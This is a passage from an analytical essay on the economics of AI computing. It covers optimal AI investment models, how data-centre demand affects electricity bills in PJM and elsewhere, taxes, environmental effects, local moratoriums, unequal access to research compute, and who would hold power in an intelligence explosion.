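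Epoch AI's GATE, a model of how AI automation affects growth, gives even larger numbers. In its standard form, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, about 60 times what the largest technology companies actually spent. The reason is that automating all work would be worth trillions of dollars a year, so getting there slightly sooner justifies enormous spending. Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's standard forecast of 23% growth in 2027, and added three frictions to see how much they would calm it down:

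- AI developers receive only part of the value they create, so they invest less.
- Investors think there is an even chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers who lose their tasks to AI can't move to other ones.

With all three, the world economy still grows by 12% a year once AI can do 40% of tasks. The first two cut the best initial investment only to about 15% of output. Potlogea and Ho take this as a reason to think the world may be investing too little. Epoch AI's own essay on waiting times gives a good reason to doubt that conclusion, since GATE doesn't properly account for how long factories and data centres take to build. Nobody could have spent $25 trillion on AI chips in 2025, because there weren't enough chips to buy.

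Faster economic growth would also delay the limit only a little. If the world economy grew by 12% a year plus 3% inflation from now on, spending that rose by 75% a year would reach 10% of output after 6.8 years instead of 5.6. A higher limit would add more time, and an economy in which AI does most of the work could sensibly invest much more in AI. But even if the limit were GATE's 24% of output, spending could grow by 75% a year only until about 2035.

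## Costs that fall on electricity customers, taxpayers and neighbours

Investors and paying customers cover most of the cost of AI computing, but some of it falls on people who had no say in the spending. Data centres share a power grid, a water supply and the air with their neighbours, and many states exempt them from taxes that other businesses pay. These costs are small compared with the price of the chips, but they can still slow the industry because the people who bear them elect the councils that decide whether the next data centre may open.

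### How one large customer changes everyone's bill

A regulated utility charges its customers enough to cover its costs plus a profit that the state regulator allows. Customers pay for fuel as the utility burns it, but they pay for power stations and lines over decades. Each year the utility collects

fixed costs = upkeep + depreciation + allowed return × investment not yet repaid.

If a utility spends $1 billion on a power line that lasts 40 years, and the regulator allows a 7% return, customers pay $95 million in the first year, before upkeep. Of this, $25 million is depreciation and $70 million is return. The regulator then divides the total among households, businesses and factories, mainly by how much electricity each group uses and how much it adds to peak demand.

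Suppose a system serves 10 gigawatts of demand and has fixed costs of $5 billion a year, or $0.5 billion per gigawatt. A home that draws two kilowatts at the busiest hour then pays $1,000 a year towards them. Data centres then add two gigawatts of demand. If the grid has spare capacity, serving them might add only $0.5 billion a year, and existing customers pay less because the fixed costs are spread over more demand. If the data centres need new power stations and lines that cost $1.5 billion a year, existing customers pay more. Their bills stay the same if the added cost is $1 billion a year, which is what the data centres would pay at the old rate.

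| Situation | Fixed costs per year | Demand | Cost per gigawatt | Home's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centres | $5.0 billion | 10 GW | $0.50 billion | $1,000 |
| Cheap to serve | $5.5 billion | 12 GW | $0.46 billion | $917 |
| Expensive to serve | $6.5 billion | 12 GW | $0.54 billion | $1,083 |
| Cheap to serve, but they leave | $5.5 billion | 10 GW | $0.55 billion | $1,100 |
| Expensive to serve, and they leave | $6.5 billion | 10 GW | $0.65 billion | $1,300 |

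The last two rows matter because a power line lasts far longer than a generation of chips. If the data centres close after ten years, the remaining customers still have 30 years of payments to make. A milder version of this problem is common even when the data centres stay open. The IEA notes that they often ask for a larger connection than they need at first and grow into it gradually, so a utility may build for two gigawatts of demand and initially sell only one.

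Utilities have reasons to take this risk. They earn their return on what they build, so serving data centres is lucrative, as the law researchers Ari Peskoe and Eliza Martin explain in CleanLaw's *Who Will Pay for Data Centers' Massive Power Bills?* Utilities also compete with each other for these customers. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) describes how a utility can offer a technology company a discount and recover the money by charging everyone else more. Regulators may not notice this. The paper cites a lawsuit, summarised in Floodlight's *Power for data centers could come at 'staggering' cost to consumers*, that accuses Duke Energy of hiding a $325 million discount to a large customer and planning to shift the cost to others.

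### Studies that found lower prices

On average, new demand in the United States seems to have lowered electricity prices until recently. EPRI, a research institute that electricity companies largely fund, estimated that data centres made average retail rates modestly lower between 2015 and 2024 than they would otherwise have been. According to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Have Data Centers Caused Electricity Rate Increases?*, this was the first study of data centres and prices designed to separate cause from correlation. Companies prefer to build where power is already cheap and plentiful, so data centres could appear to lower prices even if they had no effect.

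EPRI's *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) also tests whether utilities lower business rates at the expense of households, and finds no sign of it. When other groups of customers grew, household prices tended to fall too.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reached a similar result by comparing states. They found that faster growth in demand was associated with lower rates, and that much of the recent rise in bills came from replacing old poles and wires and repairing storm damage, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates*. In data up to 2025, North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska had strong growth in business demand and lower household prices. PJM, the grid that serves 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, was the exception.

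The IEA's explanation matches the worked case. A large, steady customer can lower bills by spreading fixed costs over more sales when a system has spare supply, but it forces the system to invest when supply is already tight. The American studies mostly cover years when the country had spare capacity, and EPRI's data end before PJM's customers began paying the higher charges in June 2025. The studies are good evidence that data centres don't have to raise bills, but a poor guide to what happens once the spare capacity is gone.

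### How PJM's auction raises household bills

PJM pays the owners of power stations to keep them available at the busiest times, through a capacity auction that it normally holds three years ahead. It forecasts peak demand, accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity, and pays every accepted power station the same price. It then bills the utilities and other companies that supply electricity, which pass the charge on to their customers.

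Because all customers pay the same price, a small increase in demand can be very expensive. Suppose a region needs 100 megawatts and the price is $100 per megawatt per day, so customers pay $10,000 a day. A data centre adds five megawatts, PJM has to accept a more expensive offer, and the price doubles. The total rises to $21,000 a day, of which the data centre pays $1,000 and everyone else pays $20,000 for the same 100 megawatts.

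Most of that extra money goes to power stations that already existed. The high price is meant to attract new ones, but they take years to build, and households pay it in the meantime. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, concludes that constraints outside the market prevent new supply from arriving quickly enough.

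In July 2026, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts of capacity for the year from June 2028, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026). At $325 per megawatt-day, that comes to $16.4 billion. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributed $6.3 billion of it to data centres. Utility Dive reports this as 38% of the total, while Carrier Management (2026) reports that data centres raised the cost by more than 60%. Both are right, since $6.3 billion is 38% of $16.4 billion and 62% of the $10.1 billion that would remain without it. Over four auctions, the monitor attributed $29.4 billion to data centres, or 46% of all capacity charges.

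For the home that draws two kilowatts at the busiest hour, a price of $325 comes to about $237 a year. Data centres would account for at most $91 of that, or less than $8 a month. The true figure is lower because data centres pay part of the $6.3 billion themselves. But the capacity charge is only one part of a bill, and the monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, says data centres have raised energy and transmission costs too.

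The monitor gets these numbers by calculating what the auction would have cost under alternative scenarios for data-centre demand, as RTO Insider describes. This is a sensible way to isolate one cause, but it assumes the supply of power would have been the same. Without data centres, some old power stations would probably have closed, so the price wouldn't have been quite as low as the monitor calculates. It is hard to dispute that data centres raised the cost, but exactly how many billions they added is less certain.

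Customers would have paid far more without a price cap, which PJM accepted after Pennsylvania's governor took legal action against the grid operator. According to Techstrong.it, the July price would have been $554.72 without the cap. At that price, the same amount of capacity would have cost about $28 billion. The cap protects households but also makes building new power stations less rewarding, and the auction still fell about 6,800 megawatts short of what PJM needs.

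Much of this money pays for data centres that don't exist yet. In the previous auction, in December 2025, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centres, $6.2 billion of it for unfinished sites, Utility Dive reported at the time. Forecasts of demand from planned data centres can be badly wrong. By November 2026, utilities had cut their forecasts of large new users so much that the 6,800-megawatt shortfall might be only 630 megawatts, according to analysts cited in Utility Dive's *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). The July auction had already set its price using the higher forecast.

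Customers elsewhere may face similar increases. A consumer group in Oregon sees clear evidence that all customers are paying to serve data centres there, according to WHYY's *As electric bills rise, evidence mounts that data centers share blame*. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and North Carolina State universities forecast that data centres and cryptocurrency mining would raise average American bills by 8% by 2030, and by as much as 25% in places like Virginia, according to NPR's *What Are AI Data Centers Doing To Your Electric Bill?* (2025). But the effect can rarely be measured from an actual bill, and NPR's October 2026 review concluded that it is hard to determine how much households benefit from data centres or how much they pay for the benefit.

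### Which remedies are binding

The firmest protection comes from large-load tariffs, special terms that state regulators approve for very large electricity users. According to OPB's *As electricity costs rise* (2026), the usual terms are long contracts, payment for the power stations and lines the customer needs, and a large deposit in case the customer fails or changes its plans. In Ohio, regulators decided in 2025 that new data centres served by the utility AEP must pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests to AEP fell from about 30 gigawatts before the rule to about 13 afterwards, which suggests that many of them had never been serious.

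Minimum payments reduce the risk to other customers but don't remove it. In the expensive version of the worked case, the data centres pay about $1.08 billion a year. If they left but still had to pay 85% of that, the home's share would be $1,116 instead of $1,300. That share would rise to $1,300 when the contract ended, unless the utility had found new customers or paid off more of the equipment.

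A tariff also can't stop a data centre from raising the price in PJM's auction. Bowring wants PJM to hold a separate auction for data centres that don't bring their own power, with 15-year contracts, so that their demand no longer affects the price for anyone else. PJM's narrower proposal is to make a one-time purchase to fill the shortfall, for up to 15 years, and charge the cost to areas where large users are growing. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power, largely accepted the first version in September 2026 but suspended it for five months to settle matters such as how to divide the cost. PJM (2026) filed an amended version in October and hopes to start buying in March 2027.

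Even then, PJM would bill the companies that supply electricity, and only the states can make those companies pass the charge on to the data centre. PJM acknowledged that the plan's success depends on this (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Federal regulators control the wholesale market and states control customer prices, so neither can solve the problem alone. When PJM proposed cutting power during shortages to large users that hadn't brought new generation, FERC rejected most of the plan, partly because it intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

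In October 2025 the US Energy Department proposed a national rule under which users of 20 megawatts or more would pay for all the grid upgrades they require, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decided that writing a national rule would be too inefficient, as Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026) explains. In June 2026 FERC instead ordered six grid operators to fix their own rules or justify them. The order to PJM calls for a standard agreement that would make large users bear the costs and risks of their upgrades, according to Akin's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026).

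Consumer advocates from five states objected that the order still leaves open who pays for upgrades to the wider network. According to Maize's *Do data centers shift costs to normal utility customers?*, the Union of Concerned Scientists found that customers in seven PJM states paid more than $4.3 billion for data-centre connections approved in a single year. The grid operators filed their proposals in November, and FERC has not yet ruled on them.

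In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises that their data centres cause. They agreed to separate rates and to pay for power stations and lines whether or not they use the electricity, according to Congress.wiki's *Expressing the sense of Congress* (2026). The only legislation the source describes is a non-binding Senate resolution that records the pledge.

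Bowring argues that the companies can't keep this promise in PJM even if they want to, because the auction charges everyone the same price. The pledge also doesn't define a company's own costs. If a new power station serves both a data centre and a growing suburb, there is no single correct way to divide the bill. This is one reason the economist Kury (2026), in *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay*, doubts that anyone can calculate a fair share. Howland (2026) reports that by August Microsoft was in a dispute over the terms of service for a planned data centre in Wisconsin.

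| Measure | What it does | Binding in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Large-load tariffs | Minimum payments, deposits, long contracts | Yes, where state regulators have approved them |
| PJM price cap | Limits the capacity price for all customers | Yes, in the auctions it covers |
| PJM's one-time purchase | Charges areas where large users are growing | Not yet, and households also need state rules |
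| FERC's orders | Make grid operators revise or defend their rules | The orders are, but the new rules are still proposals |
| White House pledge | Companies promise to cover their own costs | No |

### What taxpayers give up

Most American states exempt data centres from sales tax on servers and other equipment. This equipment is expensive, so the states lose a lot of revenue. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, gave up $928 million this way in the 2023 financial year, according to the state legislature's auditors.

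Taxpayers get few permanent jobs in return. Building a large data centre can employ more than a thousand people for a year or two, but the auditors found that a typical one then needs only about 50 staff. Suppose a company installs $10 billion of servers in a state with a 6% sales tax and employs 150 people to run them. The exemption would cost the state $600 million, or $4 million per permanent job, and the state would give up a similar amount each time the company replaced its servers.

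The better argument for exemptions is that the company would otherwise go elsewhere and the state would collect nothing. Suppose the site in this example also brings in $100 million in other taxes. The state would get that $100 million for certain with the exemption, or $700 million without it if the company still came. On average, the exemption raises more revenue only if the chance of losing the project without it is above about 86%. The chance may well be that high where a neighbouring state offers the same deal, but states as a group would collect more if none of them offered exemptions.

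Local governments often do much better than states because they can tax the buildings and equipment every year. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres bring in almost a third of the local government's revenue, allowing it to keep other property taxes down. A neighbouring county may get the power lines but none of the revenue. Residents can also find it hard to check the promises made to them. In Louisiana, Floodlight reports, a group asked the state regulator to make Meta disclose how much power its data centre would use and prove how many local jobs it would create. The site covers 3,650 acres, more than four times the area of New York's Central Park, according to Consumer Reports.

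### Air, water and carbon

On-site gas turbines reduce the power a data centre needs from the grid, which eases the burden on electricity customers, but they add to air pollution for people downwind. Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog and fine particles. A turbine without catalytic controls emits very roughly half a kilogram of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour. At that rate, the 422 megawatts of turbines xAI installed at Memphis would emit about 1,800 tonnes if they all ran for a year without controls. Catalysts can remove around 90% of this, so the harm depends heavily on whether regulators require them. xAI started its turbines before it had an air permit, arguing that temporary equipment didn't need one, and the county approved 15 of them in July 2025.

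Memphis has since paused new data centres while it writes permanent rules. Its draft law mentions backup generators, battery storage and cooling equipment as well as water and electricity, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

Large sites can also strain local water supplies. A 100-megawatt data centre that got rid of all its heat by evaporating water would use about 3.5 million litres a day, as much as 12,000 people using 300 litres each. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, a figure that became public only after a newspaper fought the city for it. A company can instead cool its chips with sealed loops and dry air. This uses almost no water on site but more electricity, so evaporation may do less damage where power is scarce and water isn't.

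Carbon emissions from data centres affect people everywhere. The IEA projects that these emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would still be only about 2% of emissions from electricity generation. It expects data centres' electricity use to roughly double by 2030 alone, so it is assuming that their power will get cleaner. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage, which is within the range economists use, the 2035 emissions would cost the world $35 billion that year. Emissions would be higher if data centres shifted towards on-site gas or if AI grew faster than the IEA expects.

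### When neighbours say no

Residents who can't get a better deal can try to stop the project. A moratorium is a temporary ban on new data centres, usually to give officials time to write rules on land, water and energy. As of early November 2026, researchers linked to the University of Virginia had reviewed more than 300 local moratoriums in force across 45 states (Hunter, 2026, *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*). Local governments passed 73 of these in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, more than in the first five months of the year combined. The researchers found only 28 for September. Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gives a higher total, which covers permanent bans and all the pauses communities have passed.

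Voters have supported tighter controls even more clearly than councils have. By the day after the midterm elections on 3 November, Americans had voted on 47 local measures about data centres, and 46 of the results favoured tighter controls. The following week, the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its pause until the end of June 2027. State governments have been more cautious. In August, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found governors and legislators hesitant to follow New York's lead. The federal government can't easily overrule the towns. A law that President Trump signed on 3 December speeds up federal permits for infrastructure, but most data centres don't need a federal permit.

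Cancellations of data-centre projects have doubled, and $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). That is less than a third of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested in the same quarter, and it would have been spent over several years. Developers also drop projects because they can't get power or finance, so local opposition doesn't explain every cancellation.

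The bans have had little effect on computing so far. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, they are holding up 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts that should open in 2027. This is probably partly because developers can move to the next county. The most common pause also lasts only one year, which may not delay a site that would have waited longer than that for electricity.

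If the industry doubles its capacity every year, losing 6% of one year's additions (2.3 of 38 gigawatts) would leave it 3% smaller, or about two weeks behind. Losing half would leave it 25% smaller and five months behind. Opposition would have to grow many times larger, or spread from towns to whole states, to cause a delay that long. It would set developers back most in the few places that already have power lines and fibre networks, because those sites are hard to replace.

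Local opposition can also lead to more opposition. If it causes a developer to cancel a project after the utility has started to build for it, the remaining customers may have to pay, which gives them another reason to object to the next project. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the Energy Department has asked PJM to track delayed and cancelled projects so that PJM can charge the right customers. The credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned that local opposition could also weaken the credit quality of data-centre projects, which would raise their borrowing costs. Developers who turn to on-site gas to avoid a dispute over electricity bills may face opposition over air pollution instead.

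AI companies could afford to settle the dispute over bills. The $6.3 billion that PJM's monitor attributes to data centres in the latest auction is about 3% of what the four companies invested in one quarter. The main obstacle is that PJM has no rule for collecting the money from them and returning it to households. Payments may do less to persuade people who object to the noise or to living near a site larger than an airport.

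## Who can afford automated research

The households and taxpayers who help pay for data centres rarely get to use them for research. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Anyone who can pay can rent some of it, but few universities can afford much.

### Four chips against 870,000

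Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers used in December 2025. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. The order is uncertain, since DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing, equivalent to about 870,000 H100 chips, for research and training.

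In a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Sharing is also common in Australia, where *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) counted an average of 355 GPUs for every 1,000 active users.

Four H100s provide 2,920 GPU-hours in a month, enough for 73 projects of the size used in the *TasteVal* test (40 hours on one chip). OpenAI's research chips could run about 16 million such projects in the same time. Developing Olmo 3, a much larger project, took 8.3 million GPU-hours. Four H100s would need 237 years to supply that much computing, while OpenAI's research chips would need less than ten hours.

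This compares one academic with a whole company. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers (an invented number) and they shared its chips equally, each would have about 435, roughly a hundred times as many as the academic. But OpenAI can also combine its chips for one large run, which 2,000 academics at different universities can't easily do.

The academic could use four H100s to run agents instead of experiments. If each H100 holds 30 agents, as in the earlier memory example, the academic could run 120 and OpenAI could run 26 million on its research chips. But that example used a fairly small model. A downloadable model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, and four H100s have only 320 gigabytes of memory. To use a model that large, the academic would have to pay for access to one that runs elsewhere. Matching the $600 a day that OpenAI's median researcher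 uses would cost $150,000 over 250 working days, about twice the salary of an American postdoctoral researcher.

### Poorer countries

The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. Some developing countries have large data centres. Oracle's site on the Indonesian island of Batam had the equivalent of about 84,000 H100s by April 2026, according to Epoch AI, far more than Britain's largest public machine. But Oracle owns the site and can sell its computing to customers abroad, so it does little for Indonesian scientists who can't pay.

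Low wages also make automation less attractive. Suppose an agent costs $300 to do research that would take a staff member four hours. A laboratory that pays its staff $150 an hour would save $300 by using the agent, but one that pays $7.50 an hour would spend ten times what its staff would cost. For the second laboratory, the agent is worth the money only if it can do work that the staff can't, or finish much sooner.

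The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) identifies access to compute as a main reason for the global divide in AI research, and notes that the divide has widened. AI companies do send poorer countries routine work, such as labelling data. The report found little evidence about which remedies would work.

### Cheaper models and bigger budgets

Falling prices help everyone who is behind. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of an answer of given quality falls about sixteenfold a year. At that rate, agent work that costs $16,000 today would cost $1,000 next year and about $60 the year after. Downloadable models also spread capability, because anyone with enough chips can run and modify them, and the best ones are only months behind the best closed models.

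Experiments get cheaper much more slowly than agents do, since a dollar buys only about 28% more computing capacity each year. A university with a fixed budget can soon afford far more agents but hardly any more training runs. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If both paid the same prices, the university's capacity would grow 1.28-fold and OpenAI's 3.8-fold, so the ratio between them would roughly triple in a year.

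A delay of a few months also matters more when progress is fast. Suppose downloadable models are six months behind the newest ones. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the newest models can handle tasks about three times as long as the downloadable ones can. If progress became twice as fast and the delay stayed the same, that factor would rise from three to ten.

Whether this matters depends on the research. Scientists who want to know what the newest models can do, or whether they are safe, have to study those models. Some of that work requires a model's weights (its parameters), which companies usually keep secret. Testing whether a training method works at the largest scale takes the budget of a frontier AI developer. The newest models also matter when researchers are competing to be first, for example to patent a drug.

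Many other projects can use last year's model or a small one. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, trained only very small models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that accepted papers on large general-purpose models typically used four GPUs, although the average was 46 because a few projects used far more. Access to more computing was associated with more citations, but some institutions with little computing also produced highly cited papers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading language processing conferences.

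These studies count only papers that were written, so they miss research that nobody could afford to do. Universities have a much worse record in building leading models. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Allen and Taufer cite an Epoch AI count that found none from academia.

Universities are in a stronger position in fields that need physical experiments, because they already have many laboratories.

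### What governments provide

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in 2024 and has supported about 900 research teams and educators. Companies provide much of its computing. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the programme, says Nvidia pledged $24 million worth of computing and Microsoft $20 million in credits. Together, these pledges would cover about eight hours of spending under OpenAI's 2026 computing budget. NSF also announced that the cloud company Voltage Park donated a million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. If 900 teams shared those hours equally, each could run four chips for less than 12 days.

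Donors can also influence what gets studied. Anthropic offered access to Claude to ten researchers working on climate change, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety and social effects. Every provider has a representative on the committee that matches projects to computers, according to *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026). Applicants who want only government computing can ask that the companies not see their proposals.

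The NAIRR programme is becoming permanent. Bruch (2026) reports that NSF is paying $35 million over five years for a centre to run it. This $7 million a year pays for coordinating computers, so NAIRR will still depend on other budgets and donors for most of the chips.

Britain and the European Union run more of their own machines. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a call from UKRI, Britain's national research funder. EuroHPC JU, which buys supercomputers for the EU, supports 19 "AI Factories", public computing centres with staff to help users. It expects the largest to have about 25,000 advanced processors each (*AI Factories/AI Gigafactories*, 2026).

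The table compares these machines with Colossus 2, which Epoch AI projected would have the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s from July 2026. The table counts each public chip as one H100, which understates the performance of the newest ones.

| Machine | Chips | Share of Colossus 2 | Time to supply Olmo 3's 8.3 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's state AI supercomputer | 264 | 0.02% | 3.6 years |
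| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 0.5% | 9 weeks |
| Largest European AI Factories (expected) | 25,000 each | 2% | 2 weeks |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 100% | 8 hours |

No single project gets a whole public supercomputer. The next table converts typical awards into the number of GPUs a team could run continuously throughout the award. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* covers the larger British awards, and EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* covers the European route for small companies. The figures for European science come from EuroHPC JU (2025), assuming four GPUs per node (a single server).

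| Route | Award | GPUs in constant use | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Gateway | 10,000 GPU-hours in 3 months | 5 | Short staff review, then a partial lottery |
| Britain, Innovator | 50,000–150,000 GPU-hours in 6 months | 11–34 | Applicants review each other, then a partial lottery |
| EU, Fast Lane | up to 50,000 GPU-hours in 3 months | 23 | Small companies, first come, first served |
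| EU, AI for Science | 20,000–90,000 node-hours in 6 months | 18–82 | Projects chosen by expert reviewers |

For three months, even the smallest of these awards would more than double the computing available to an academic with four GPUs. Researchers who win a Gateway award also get access quickly, about a month after applying. But the Innovator call offered only two million GPU-hours in total, enough for 13 to 40 projects, and UKRI can pause a project if the country urgently needs the machine.

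Who benefits from shared computing depends as much on allocation rules as on capacity. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at America's most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on shared national machines between 2014 and 2023. Those universities have staff who help to write proposals, while a lecturer elsewhere may have to write one alone between classes. Britain's Gateway route gives priority to people who haven't used its AI machines before, and NAIRR accepts proposals of under three pages. Both rules should help, but they don't give researchers more time to do the research.

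Europe's planned "gigafactories" would narrow the gap in hardware. The EU's call for tenders covers four sites with at least 75,000 processors each and three with at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). By 2028 each processor will probably be several times as powerful as an H100, so the seven sites together could exceed Colossus 2 as it is now. Private sites are growing too, and Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion will have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

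Governments would contribute up to €10 billion of the €30 billion for European capacity by buying computing time in advance, and private investors would supply the rest (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, 2026). The EU has firmly committed about €1 billion so far. EuroHPC JU postponed the deadline for the four smaller sites to February 2027 because some countries needed more time to approve their budgets (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026).

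Britain plans to expand its public AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030. If that means 20 times Isambard-AI, the result would be about a tenth of Colossus 2's present size. Public computing on this scale can support a lot of good science, but outsiders couldn't use it to repeat what the leading companies do.

### Who would control an intelligence explosion

Forethought argues that the distribution of power depends on which feedback loops an intelligence explosion needs. If better software is enough, the owners of existing chips and algorithms would control the explosion. It would most likely happen in the United States, and one company could pull so far ahead that nobody else could catch up.

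If the explosion also needs better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence because their companies make essential parts and machines. If it needs many more factories, mines and power stations, countries that can build quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, are more likely to play a large role. Forethought expects power to be most widely spread in this last case.

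Chips and algorithms often have different owners, which complicates the first case. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing. If an explosion began at Anthropic, Amazon and Google, which supply much of its hardware, might be able to demand a share of control. Google has a leading laboratory and a huge stock of chips, so it would depend less on others.

A serious objection to the idea that physical needs spread power is that expensive inputs exclude everyone who can't pay for them. The five largest owners increased their share of AI computing during a building boom that involved suppliers in many countries. Eighteen EU governments have agreed to buy gigafactory time together, but they still depend on private investors for most of the money.

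A company or country that supplies an explosion has power over it only if it can refuse to sell and the buyer can't go elsewhere. ASML is in that position, subject to its government's export rules, but a copper mine isn't, because buyers can turn to other mines. A long supply chain may therefore give power to a few companies and governments while the rest only earn money. Forethought itself notes that authoritarian countries may have an advantage in rapid industrial growth. If so, power could be spread across more countries but held by fewer people within each.

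Forethought's argument is strongest about timing. A software explosion that lasted six months could end before a comparable downloadable model appeared. An industrial explosion that took ten years would give rivals time to copy the models and governments time to write rules, even if few of them could afford to build similar factories.

### Whether the people who pay are the ones who benefit

Investors pay for most of the computing but may not get most of the benefit. When competition drives down the price of AI work, much of the value goes to users. A scientist who designs a useful protein with a cheap model benefits from billions of dollars of other people's spending, even if the company that trained the model never makes a profit.

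Other people pay without choosing to. People who buy $100 phones pay more because AI companies have bought up memory. They are also more likely than American scientists to live in countries with almost no computing for research. Households on the PJM grid pay higher capacity charges whether or not they use AI. They might later benefit from a new medicine, but so would people who paid nothing, and the company that developed it would own the patent.

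Public computing has a better claim to serve the taxpayers who fund it, especially when researchers publish their results. But some of the money will still go to America, which will supply the gigafactories' chips (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). EuroHPC JU also gives small companies free computing time. In return, it asks AI Factory users to acknowledge the computing in their publications, help publicise the work and write a report, but these general conditions don't include a share of any profits.
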